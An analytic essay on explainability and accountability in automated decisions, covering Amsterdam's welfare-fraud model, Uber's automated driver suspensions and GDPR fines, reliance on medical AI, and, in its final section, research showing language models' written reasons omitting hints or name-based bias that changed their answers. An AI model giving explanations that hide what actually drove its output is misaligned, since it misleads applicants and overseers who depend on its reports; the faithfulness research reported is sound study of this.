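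The city's own account is more favourable. According to its project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' figures are easier to check because they are published, but the city ran the tests on the journalists' behalf and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in late November 2023.

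The original version is the clearest evidence that an explainable system can be unjust. Anyone with access could see how it calculated a score, yet it subjected people with non-Western nationalities to much more needless suspicion. Nationality wasn't one of the 15 characteristics it used, so an explanation of one person's score would not have mentioned it. The city discovered the problem by comparing results across groups, as investigators of loan decisions also have to do.

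Explainability still helped outsiders examine the system and criticise the choices behind it. But the city had left the political question until late. Its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, recommended ending the project in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. In response, the city removed some characteristics, including age, but continued the project. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide.

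Dropping the model did not make the process fair either. The city went back to caseworkers, who in its earlier tests had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city had promised to study human bias in the welfare process but repeatedly postponed the study. The kind of justification Pamuk proposes would have to cover the caseworkers as well as the software.

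### Opacity and remedies in the United Kingdom

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that people often don't know an AI system has affected them, and that it may be unclear why the system produced its result. The SyRI case raised similar problems. Witnesses also described harms such as the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people.

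The committee is particularly concerned about the right to an effective remedy. Many British regulators deal with some of the harms of AI, but none coordinates the others, and the committee concludes that some people who are harmed will get no redress. It wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, with strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights. It also wants the law to place responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent harm, because developers can currently pass too much liability to the organisations that use their systems.

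A regulator could inspect a system that officials have good reason to keep secret, providing the independent check that SyRI lacked. It could also compare results across groups. But if the regulator relied mainly on complaints, it would miss people who don't know that a system has flagged them, so public bodies would also have to notify those people or open their systems to routine inspection. The committee recommends banning the most dangerous uses of AI.

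## Uber drivers cut off by software: having someone who answers for the decision

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software could stop drivers in Europe from working without any employee reviewing their cases. It temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that this included taking detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low passenger ratings could also lead to a temporary block and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, a permanent one if the ratings stayed low. Unlike the people SyRI flagged, blocked drivers noticed at once, because their income from Uber stopped.

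### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of personal data outside the EU and its automated blocking of accounts. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

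A group of London drivers, supported by their union, took Uber and its competitor Ola to court in Amsterdam. They relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, as CK did in Austria. According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), they wanted to know how the companies matched drivers with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

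The Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of their requests in three rulings on 4 April 2023. The companies had to disclose which factors they had considered and how much weight these generally carried, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The court accepted that the companies could protect their trade secrets, but not by withholding everything.

One of the rulings concerned drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and blocked without speaking to them. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the court found that Uber had not shown that these investigations were much more than a "purely symbolic act". In October 2023, the court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*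 (2023) reports that the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

The Dutch authority announced its decision on the French complaint on 21 August 2026 and fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts this at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

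Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said it usually blocked drivers suspected of fraud only briefly and had never automated a permanent deactivation. It told Reuters that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings, but that figure does not show how many drivers it blocked over suspected fraud. Gore-Langton (2026) adds in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* that Uber's current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension.

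The authority accepts that Uber has ended the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October. The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that had helped them request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

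### Two breaches and two demands

The authority found that Uber had made significant decisions about drivers without human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

A company could commit either breach without the other. Suppose Uber blocked every driver whose average rating fell below 4.6, and the app told a driver that his had fallen to 4.55. He would have an accurate explanation, but nobody would have considered whether he should lose his work. Or a manager might study his file, block his account and tell him nothing.

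Neither finding implies that the software was too complex to explain, and a minimum rating is a very simple rule. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, objected instead that "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A driver who gets only an explanation learns what the rule was, but a human reviewer can also listen to the driver, make an exception and defend the decision afterwards.

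The Amsterdam court held that the right to information about a system's logic covers only fully automated decisions. If a company adds a genuine human reviewer, a driver may therefore lose the right to learn how the software assessed him, even if the reviewer relied heavily on its assessment. Metikoš criticises this reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information although the decision was not fully automated. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment has since reduced the problem in cases where one company draws strongly on another's score.

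Human reviewers also have to do more than sign off on the software's decisions. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority said that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. PPC Land reports that almost 40% of the Dutch people in the authority's survey did not know they could demand a human reviewer.

### Who answers to whom

Accountability is a relation between someone who has to answer and someone who can demand an answer. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who calls the two sides the actor and the forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A survey cited in *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) found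 that research on algorithmic accountability typically follows his definition.

Uber has had to answer to several forums, for different things:

| Forum | What Uber answers for | Possible or actual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who disputes a suspension | The decision about him | Uber may restore his account, but he can't force it to |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Refusing to give drivers information | An order to disclose it, then €584,000 in penalties |
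| Dutch data protection authority | Automating decisions and informing drivers too little | A fine of €824,990,000, which Uber has appealed |

The driver has the most at stake but the least power, so an explanation helps him mainly if he can take it to a court, regulator or reviewer who can change the decision.

For those who do have power, an explanation can help locate the fault. Imagine the software flags a driver for detours during a week when a bridge was closed. If an investigator learns that the software compared his routes with the shortest ones on an outdated map, she knows the driver did nothing wrong. She can then ask who was supposed to update the map, and who decided to block accounts without checking for closures. The engineers can correct the map before the software blocks anyone else.

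But the explanation doesn't settle who should bear the cost. The map supplier may have promised daily updates, or Uber may have known the updates were late. To find out, the investigator needs contracts, emails and records of who approved what. Lima and colleagues recommend reviewability, an approach in which organisations keep such records from the decision to commission a system through to later audits. Even with complete records, the driver can get the account back only if somebody has the duty and the authority to act on them.

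### How explanations can shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that explanations may also make it harder to see who is responsible. They think explanations that a system produces after its decision can misdirect blame in two ways.

People may blame the system itself. According to T. M. Scanlon, we blame others in response to the reasons they acted on, so a system that appears to give reasons can look like a suitable target, although it can't suffer punishment or make amends. Its apparent reasons may also make its decisions seem intentional, and people tend to blame intentional acts more.

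People may also blame the person the system decided about. If a driver learns from a counterfactual explanation what would have saved his account, others may conclude that he could have controlled the outcome. Lima and colleagues argue that such control is often an illusion, for example when a lender tells someone without savings that she needed more collateral.

The driver with the 4.55 average shows how this could happen. If he had 100 ratings, 13 more five-star trips would have raised his average to just over 4.6. This counterfactual is correct, but he can't act on it because he can't take trips while Uber blocks his account. It also suggests that he should have served his passengers better, although some of them may have marked him down for his accent or for traffic, and Uber chose 4.6 as the minimum.

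Companies could exploit this deliberately. Lima and colleagues connect their argument to "agency laundering", Rubel, Castro and Pham's term for distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by attributing it to an algorithm. For example, a company could send a driver an explanation that draws attention to his conduct and away from the company's rule.

The evidence for these effects is mostly indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one in which they blamed a system that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. But people blamed the systems whether or not explanations were given. The claim that explanations increase the blame is inferred from general theories of blame. In Uber's case, the Dutch authority held the company responsible, not its software or its drivers. Misplaced blame seems more dangerous where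 no regulator or court examines the case. Lima and colleagues also worry that public opinion will influence how governments regulate AI.

They would keep explanations, but recommend asking at the outset whether a system needs them. They favor models that people can interpret directly, because designers then have to deal with the model's reasoning during development. They also want developers to test explanations on the people who will receive them, and governments to impose binding rules so that companies can't substitute explanations for regulation.

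### Reasons for the person who decides

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend explanations as a way of making someone responsible, but they want the decision-maker to receive the explanation before deciding. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a system that recommends whom to hire. It recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. Herbert has no reason to suspect this, since a trustworthy body has accredited the system, and he follows the recommendation.

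Baum and colleagues give two reasons why someone should be responsible for such a decision. Herbert will probably take more care if others can blame him for discriminating. April should also be able to demand an apology or amends from someone, which a victim of a natural disaster can't do. The developers may be the wrong people to hold responsible, because many people contributed to the system and perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result. They may even have built the least biased system possible. Philosophers call a situation in which nobody seems to be a fair target for blame a responsibility gap.

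Letting Herbert make the final decision is not enough to make him responsible for discriminating against April. People are responsible for an action only if they can know what they are doing in the relevant sense. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her. If the system disclosed that it had relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how it had ranked similar applicants.

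The problem is worse when the system's recommendation conflicts with Herbert's own judgement. Suppose he considers April one of the three best candidates, but the system does not rank her among them. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without the reasons for the ranking, he can only choose arbitrarily between it and his own judgement. If he follows the system only when he already agrees with it, it is of no use to him. Baum and colleagues concede that past performance can sometimes settle the matter, though it is hard to establish how often a system has found the best applicant.

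They want the system to cite the most important information that actually led to its recommendation, even if that information is false. Herbert can then adopt these reasons as his own or reject them. This works only if the cited reasons are the real ones, because an invented but respectable reason would mislead him about what he was doing.

The argument applies less strongly to a driver accused of fraud. A reviewer in Kraków could look at the route, check for road closures and call the driver, without knowing how the software came to flag the driver. Hiring offers fewer facts that could settle the question. But a reviewer with hundreds of cases a day would benefit from knowing which trips triggered the flag.

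Baum and colleagues want to inform the person who decides, while Lima and colleagues worry mostly about explanations given after a decision, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Some tension remains, because Lima and colleagues expect people to blame the kind of system that offers reasons as a colleague would. It would help if the reviewer gave the driver her own reasons under her own name. But Lima and colleagues warn that the people who use a system may take on blame that belongs to its designers. A reviewer who has two minutes for each case and no power to change the rating rule should not have to answer for that rule.

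### What companies must now explain to workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses both the drivers' demands, and it covers self-employed people as well as employees. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Under Article 11, workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform can't avoid explaining by adding a human reviewer. The platform must also name a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision with the worker.

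If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must receive a substantiated reply within two weeks. Article 9 also requires platforms to tell workers in advance what kinds of decisions the system makes or supports, which main factors it considers and how important they are.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country missed that deadline, workers there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

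Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October, implements part of an older directive on working conditions. It applies to employees in any industry, generally if their employment lasts more than four weeks. *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers must tell each employee in writing if they use automated decision-making systems. If a system contributes to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain the system's guidelines, criteria and operating rules. Employers must give this information to new employees before they start, and to existing employees within 30 working days if they request it.

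The employer has to describe the system in concrete terms and can't just refer to a law or a collective agreement. But this duty only covers how the system works in general. An employee who lost a promotion could learn that the system counts absences, but the decree would not entitle her to learn how many it counted in her case or which manager accepted the result.

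## Medical AI: whether explanations make trust well founded

A dermatologist thinks a patient's mole is harmless, but a diagnostic system classifies it as cancer. On average, the system is more accurate than doctors with her experience. She opens a heat map of the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the system's answer and sees that they lie far from the mole. She concludes that the system is probably wrong and keeps her own diagnosis.

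*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) uses a similar case to show how an explanation could help a doctor. Like Herbert, the manager in the hiring example, she makes the decision and needs to know when to rely on the system. The heat map helps her only if it faithfully shows what the system responded to. If the system responded to the mole but the heat map highlighted other pixels, it would lead her to ignore a correct warning. She can also check in other ways, such as a biopsy, which would show whether the mole is cancerous even if nobody knew how the system reached its answer.

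### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The dermatologist trusts the system if she expects it to help her when she is unsure and has something to lose. The system is trustworthy if it does its job dependably and so deserves her trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour, and she relies on the system when she follows its advice.

How much people trust a source of advice doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't trust a bank adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A survey in which doctors say they trust a system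 is therefore weak evidence that they follow it at the right times.

Reliance is appropriate, roughly, if the doctor follows the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose that the dermatologist and the system disagree about 40 moles in a year, and that the system is correct on 30 and she is correct on 10. After seeing its answers, she switches to the correct diagnosis for 12 of the 30, which Schemmer and colleagues would call a relative AI reliance of 40%, and keeps her own for 7 of the 10, a relative self-reliance of 70%. If she always followed the system, her relative AI reliance would be 100% and her relative self-reliance 0%.

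With the system's help, she gets 19 of the 40 right instead of 10, but the system alone would have got 30. She corrects 7 of its mistakes and rejects 18 of its correct answers, and she would do better than the system only if the first number were larger than the second. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the system together outperform both the person alone and the system alone. That standard is demanding, since she fails it even though her patients already benefit from the system.

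An explanation is useful here if it helps her tell the 30 moles from the 10. If it only makes her follow the system more often, the hospital could get the same result by instructing her to follow it.

### The case against requiring explanations

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not prefer explainable systems to more accurate ones where doctors know little about the causes of disease. Doctors routinely use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), who reviewed 34 publications on explainability in medicine and found no consensus, quote other authors who give paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery as examples. London considered the opacity of machine learning "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". In his view, when a hospital chooses a less accurate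 system because it is easier to explain, it harms the patients whose diseases the system misses and those the system sends for unnecessary tests.

Critics in the same review reply that the results of a drug trial often apply in other hospitals, whereas an AI system may perform much worse even in another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many of the photographs unusable. Another critic points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows what she based her decision on, and can hesitate if the trials included few people of her patient's age or ethnicity.

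Both replies give good reasons for caution, but neither clearly requires an explanation of individual outputs. A trial in the Thai hospital would reveal the lighting problem. A doctor could use a description of the patients in the training data to check whether her own patient resembles them. Hospitals can provide both forms of transparency for a system that nobody can explain.

London's argument also applies only if the opaque system is more accurate. As Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

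Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position in 2021 with a theory they call computational reliabilism. They hold that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them is trustworthy most of the time. If a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, a doctor is justified in trusting the dose even though nobody can explain it.

They use "reliable" to mean more than a good score on a test. Durán has since defined a reliable algorithm as one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of "reliability indicators". These indicators come from formal methods, performance measurements, expert competence and the research community's practices. Buijsman illustrates the difference with a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would not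 be reliable in this sense, because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality.

The broader definition makes the theory more plausible, but it may bring back some need for explanation. Experts can reject the criminality system because they know it uses only faces. But a photograph of a mole may also contain a ruler or a pen mark, and experts can't judge whether the system uses suitable evidence until they know whether it responds to the mole or to these other objects. They could find out with heat maps or by testing it on altered photographs. Durán and Jongsma seem undecided, since, as Ferrario and Loi point out, they describe transparency in one place as not always necessary and in another as necessary but insufficient.

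If the dermatologist knows only that the system is right in three out of four disagreements, she should follow it every time, even though it will be wrong in about a quarter of them. To have a reason to depart from it, she needs evidence about the particular mole, and the heat map might supply some.

### Whose trust an explanation can support

Ferrario and Loi define trusting something as relying on it with little or no monitoring. On this view, an explanation would support a doctor's trust in a system if it gave her good reason to believe the system was trustworthy, and if she monitored it less because of that belief. They doubt that explanations do either. Tests, not explanations, show how reliable a system is, and a dermatologist who studies a heat map before accepting an answer is monitoring the system rather than trusting it.

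Someone could object that developers use explanations to find faults, and that doctors have more reason to trust a system once the faults are gone. Ferrario and Loi answer that doctors' trust then rests on tests of the improved system, regardless of how the developers found the faults.

The patient is in a different position because she relies on the doctor and the system together. Only if explanations help the doctor catch the system's mistakes do they give her more reason to trust the two together. Her trust then rests partly on the doctor not fully trusting the system. She is unlikely to see figures on how often this doctor is right when using this system, so Ferrario and Loi think she can reasonably take the availability of explanations as a sign of reliability. They present this as a philosophical argument and call for research to test it.

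### What happened when researchers tested reliance

Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and asked each to decide whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first gave their own answer, then saw the AI system's answer and could change theirs. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system, a form of feature attribution.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
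|---|---|---|
| Correct before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Correct after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Participants who saw only the system's advice kept about 72% of their correct answers and 70% of their wrong ones when it disagreed with them, so they could apparently hardly tell good advice from bad. Those who saw the highlighted words kept 69% of their correct answers but only 61% of their wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have helped a little. But the increase in switching to correct advice was only borderline significant, and the explanations did not help people reject wrong advice. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so the participants had little knowledge to check the explanations against, much less than a dermatologist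 has.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the accuracy of advice affects people's work, but did not test explanations. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received advice from a system that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and they knew which system they had.

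His main finding is that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one. He suggests that they paid less attention because they expected the better system to be right. Recruiters without AI took about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% system took about as long, while those with the 75% system took nine or ten seconds longer.

The evidence for this finding is weaker than it sounds. Recruiters chose correctly about 74% of the time with the 85% accurate system and 75% of the time with the 75% accurate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer only in a score that also included the recruiters' confidence, and even that was borderline. Neither group did worse than the recruiters without AI, who were right 72% of the time.

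Two medical experiments tested explanations. In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from case descriptions, with predictions from AI models. Some of the models were deliberately biased and made the clinicians less accurate. Heat maps that could have revealed the bias did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes the other experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI system's prediction. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Because the surgeons always saw the prediction first, many may have made up their minds before they saw the heat map.

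More recent work suggests that the content of an explanation matters. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The paper also summarises an experiment in which 400 people worked with one of three alternatives to explanations, such as a permanent warning or highlighted uncertain words. These alternatives reduced overreliance in some cases but generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

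Telling people how accurate a system is may work better than some explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and finds that accuracy information did more than heat maps to help people recognise when to follow the system.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes, as London does, have reason to want explanations. The quality of the final decisions depends on the doctor as well as the system's accuracy, because a doctor usually decides whether to follow its output. She may ignore good advice or accept bad advice without checking it. Hospitals also need to correct mistakes over time, which is harder if nobody knows why they happened.

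He cites both Schemmer and Dell'Acqua in support of the first point, but the hotel experiment doesn't support it. He describes its system as 86% accurate and blames the poor results on participants who kept their own answers. The system was that accurate in general, but the researchers had selected the 16 reviews so that it was right about exactly half of them. Participants who always followed it would have scored 50%, less than they scored alone. The experiment therefore can't show that people failed to use an accurate system's advice.

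Dell'Acqua's results support Buijsman better, though not in the way their title suggests. Recruiters using a system that was right 85% of the time were right only 74% of the time, so they lost most of its advantage. But they would have done better by following it blindly, so someone who shares London's view could conclude that the system should decide alone and that explanations are unnecessary.

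Buijsman also claims that explanations would improve the final decisions, but there is less evidence for this. He concedes that people perform little or no better with common explanations such as feature attributions and counterfactuals. He suspects that these explanations don't produce understanding, because people who receive them are no better at predicting what the system will do. That is plausible, but then the evidence for his claim has to come from other kinds of explanation. He cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check reduced excessive reliance. In another study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. Those who had received only answers kept relying on it, and he thinks explanations reduce this risk.

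Buijsman's point about correcting mistakes depends less on these experiments. Like the Houston teachers, patients can't dispute the reasoning behind a decision without knowing what it was, and developers need to find the cause of a mistake to prevent it from happening again. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could easily guess the reason from the moon's shape and colour, but many mistakes are subtler. But he admits that a better explanation may not lead to a better system, because developers can often do little except retrain it with different data.

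He also accepts that if an opaque system improves outcomes despite these problems, outcomes are no argument for replacing it with a less accurate process that people can explain. The neurosurgeons' results suggest that an opaque system can improve outcomes, since most of their improvement came from the prediction alone.

Buijsman therefore adds procedural reasons, which apply whatever the outcome. They include Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy, Vaassen's from autonomy and Lazar's from legitimacy. He also cites Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that a fair trial gives defendants a chance to be heard even if the court would have reached the right verdict without hearing them. A hospital can partly meet such demands by publishing what a system is for, how often it is wrong and how staff supervise it, but this would not help a patient challenge her own diagnosis.

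### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Since current methods can't explain many AI systems properly, a strict requirement would keep those systems out of medicine. Buijsman proposes that people should be able to explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the system that supported it. He would avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision itself, such as "this patient has sepsis", and give AI a different role. He describes three examples:

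- A system suggests possible diagnoses for a patient who may have sepsis, and tests that would narrow them down. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can explain it from the test results.
- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either saw signs of cancer, the woman had further tests. The procedure saved work and detected more cancers.
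- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly enough. An employee assesses the rest without AI and can explain any rejection.

Keeping the judgements independent may also improve accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses data from earlier experiments, reports that combining the independent judgements of people and AI systems is more accurate than giving people the system's advice. The dermatologist could do this by recording her diagnosis before she sees the system's, and taking a biopsy whenever the two disagree. Nobody would have to explain the system, but in the example above, 40 patients a year would need a biopsy.

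The proposal still leaves some decisions that nobody can explain. If only the AI system flags a woman's scan, she has to return for tests even though the radiologist saw nothing wrong. The tests will explain her diagnosis, but there may be nobody who can tell her why the system flagged the scan. Buijsman acknowledges that false alarms can have serious consequences.

The insurance example has a similar weakness. If the system gives lower scores to claims from a particular group, employees will examine that group's claims more closely and probably reject more of them. Each rejection could come with a good explanation, while the insurer approved similar claims from other customers without examining them. Amsterdam's welfare model also only selected applications for a human to check, yet it placed an unfair burden on some groups. Buijsman's solution explains why the insurer rejected a claim but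 not why an employee examined it, so the insurer would also have to compare the groups.

### What a patient needs to know before agreeing

Informed consent is a separate reason for explanation, and better accuracy does not remove it. A doctor could rely on a system exactly when they should and still treat a patient who has not given informed consent. According to Blackman and Veerapen, the dispute is about whether a patient must understand the process behind a diagnosis or recommendation, or only the possible benefits and harms.

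Suppose the dermatologist recommends removing the mole. Before agreeing, the patient needs to know how likely it is to be cancer, what the operation involves, what could go wrong and what might happen if she waits. It may also matter to her that software contributed to the diagnosis and that her doctor disagreed with the software. She probably doesn't need to know which pixels influenced the software, just as few patients ask how a laboratory analyses their blood.

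Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with conditions whose cause nobody knows and with diagnoses that a doctor reaches by ruling out the alternatives. Patients already consent to treatment in both cases with an incomplete explanation. The comparison works best if the doctor can say what she ruled out and how. If she only repeats the system's answer, the patient has less information on which to base consent. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque systems that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all opaque systems in medicine. They say many arguments for explainability wrongly assume that a doctor who consults an opaque system has handed the decision over to it.

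In shared decision-making, the doctor and patient choose together among the options, which requires more than the patient's consent to a single proposal. Suppose a system recommends chemotherapy because its developers ranked treatments by how long patients survive. A patient who would rather have fewer months at home than more in hospital needs to know about that ranking. She could learn about it from a one-sentence description of the system's goal, but not from a causal explanation of how the system processed her scans. The philosopher Berman Chan, whom Buijsman cites, goes further and argues that doctors can't respect patients' dignity and autonomy unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. A doctor who uses the system only to choose tests could meet this requirement.

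In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* (2022), Tae Wan Kim and Bryan Routledge discuss companies that use people's data in ways neither side can fully foresee. If consent had to cover everything in advance, nobody could give it. They propose treating consent instead as an assurance of trust in an incomplete transaction. People agree without knowing everything that will happen, and in return the company owes them an explanation later.

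The argument also applies to medicine. A woman who agrees to breast screening with AI can't know in advance how the system will assess her scan. If it misses a tumour, she can reasonably ask what happened, even if the explanation comes too late to change her treatment. The error rate she accepted beforehand would not explain why the system missed her tumour.

But the argument does not establish how detailed the answer has to be. Even if the hospital doesn't know why the system missed her tumour, it may be able to tell her that the radiologist also saw nothing, that the system had worked normally that day and that tumours like hers are hard to detect. That might be enough to keep her trust, especially if the hospital also admits what it can't explain. If it knows that it could never say more than this, it should tell her so before she agrees to the screening.

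## Language models that write their own explanations

A hospital may not know why its AI system missed a tumour, but a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will produce a reason almost every time someone asks for one. Suppose an employer uses such a model to screen job applications. The model recommends against interviewing an applicant and produces the reason that she has solid technical skills but has never led a team. The applicant gets an explanation of her own case in plain language, at almost no cost to the employer.

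But a language model produces this sentence as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It has learned from its training data what respectable reasons for rejecting someone look like. This process doesn't guarantee that her lack of leadership experience affected the recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without reflecting what influenced the output. The applicant can't tell the difference by checking the facts, because even if she has never led a team, the model may have rejected her for another reason.

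### CVs that differ only in the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, although every prompt told the models not to discriminate. The differences favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. That direction may not last, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias reversed between generations of models.

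The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasons. This was also true for the 63 CVs on which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when the name changed. Some models favoured candidates whose CVs listed the alumni network of a historically Black college, which is the kind of clue that Herbert, the manager in the earlier hiring example, needed to see.

### How researchers test faithfulness

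Because researchers cannot simply look up a model's real reason for an answer, they use hints to test the reasons it states. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the stated reasons mention it. If a hint changes 200 answers and the reasons mention it in 80 of those cases, the model's faithfulness rate is 40%.

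Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for language models in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added hints to the prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their "chain of thought", the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering, did not mention the hint.

Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of them with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

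Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned them in about 70% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 40% to 90%. Models mentioned hints from unauthorised access to the answer key 79% of the time, but mentioned claims that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the criterion for a mention was broader. A different way of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. Quoting any of these figures as a model's general level of honesty would be unwise, but every model left out some of the hints that had changed its answers.

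Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer, which may be all that a user sees. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possible explanation is that the final answers left out the hint because they were short, since the prompt only required the models to select an answer. Either way, an employer that forwards only the final answer may withhold the more informative text.

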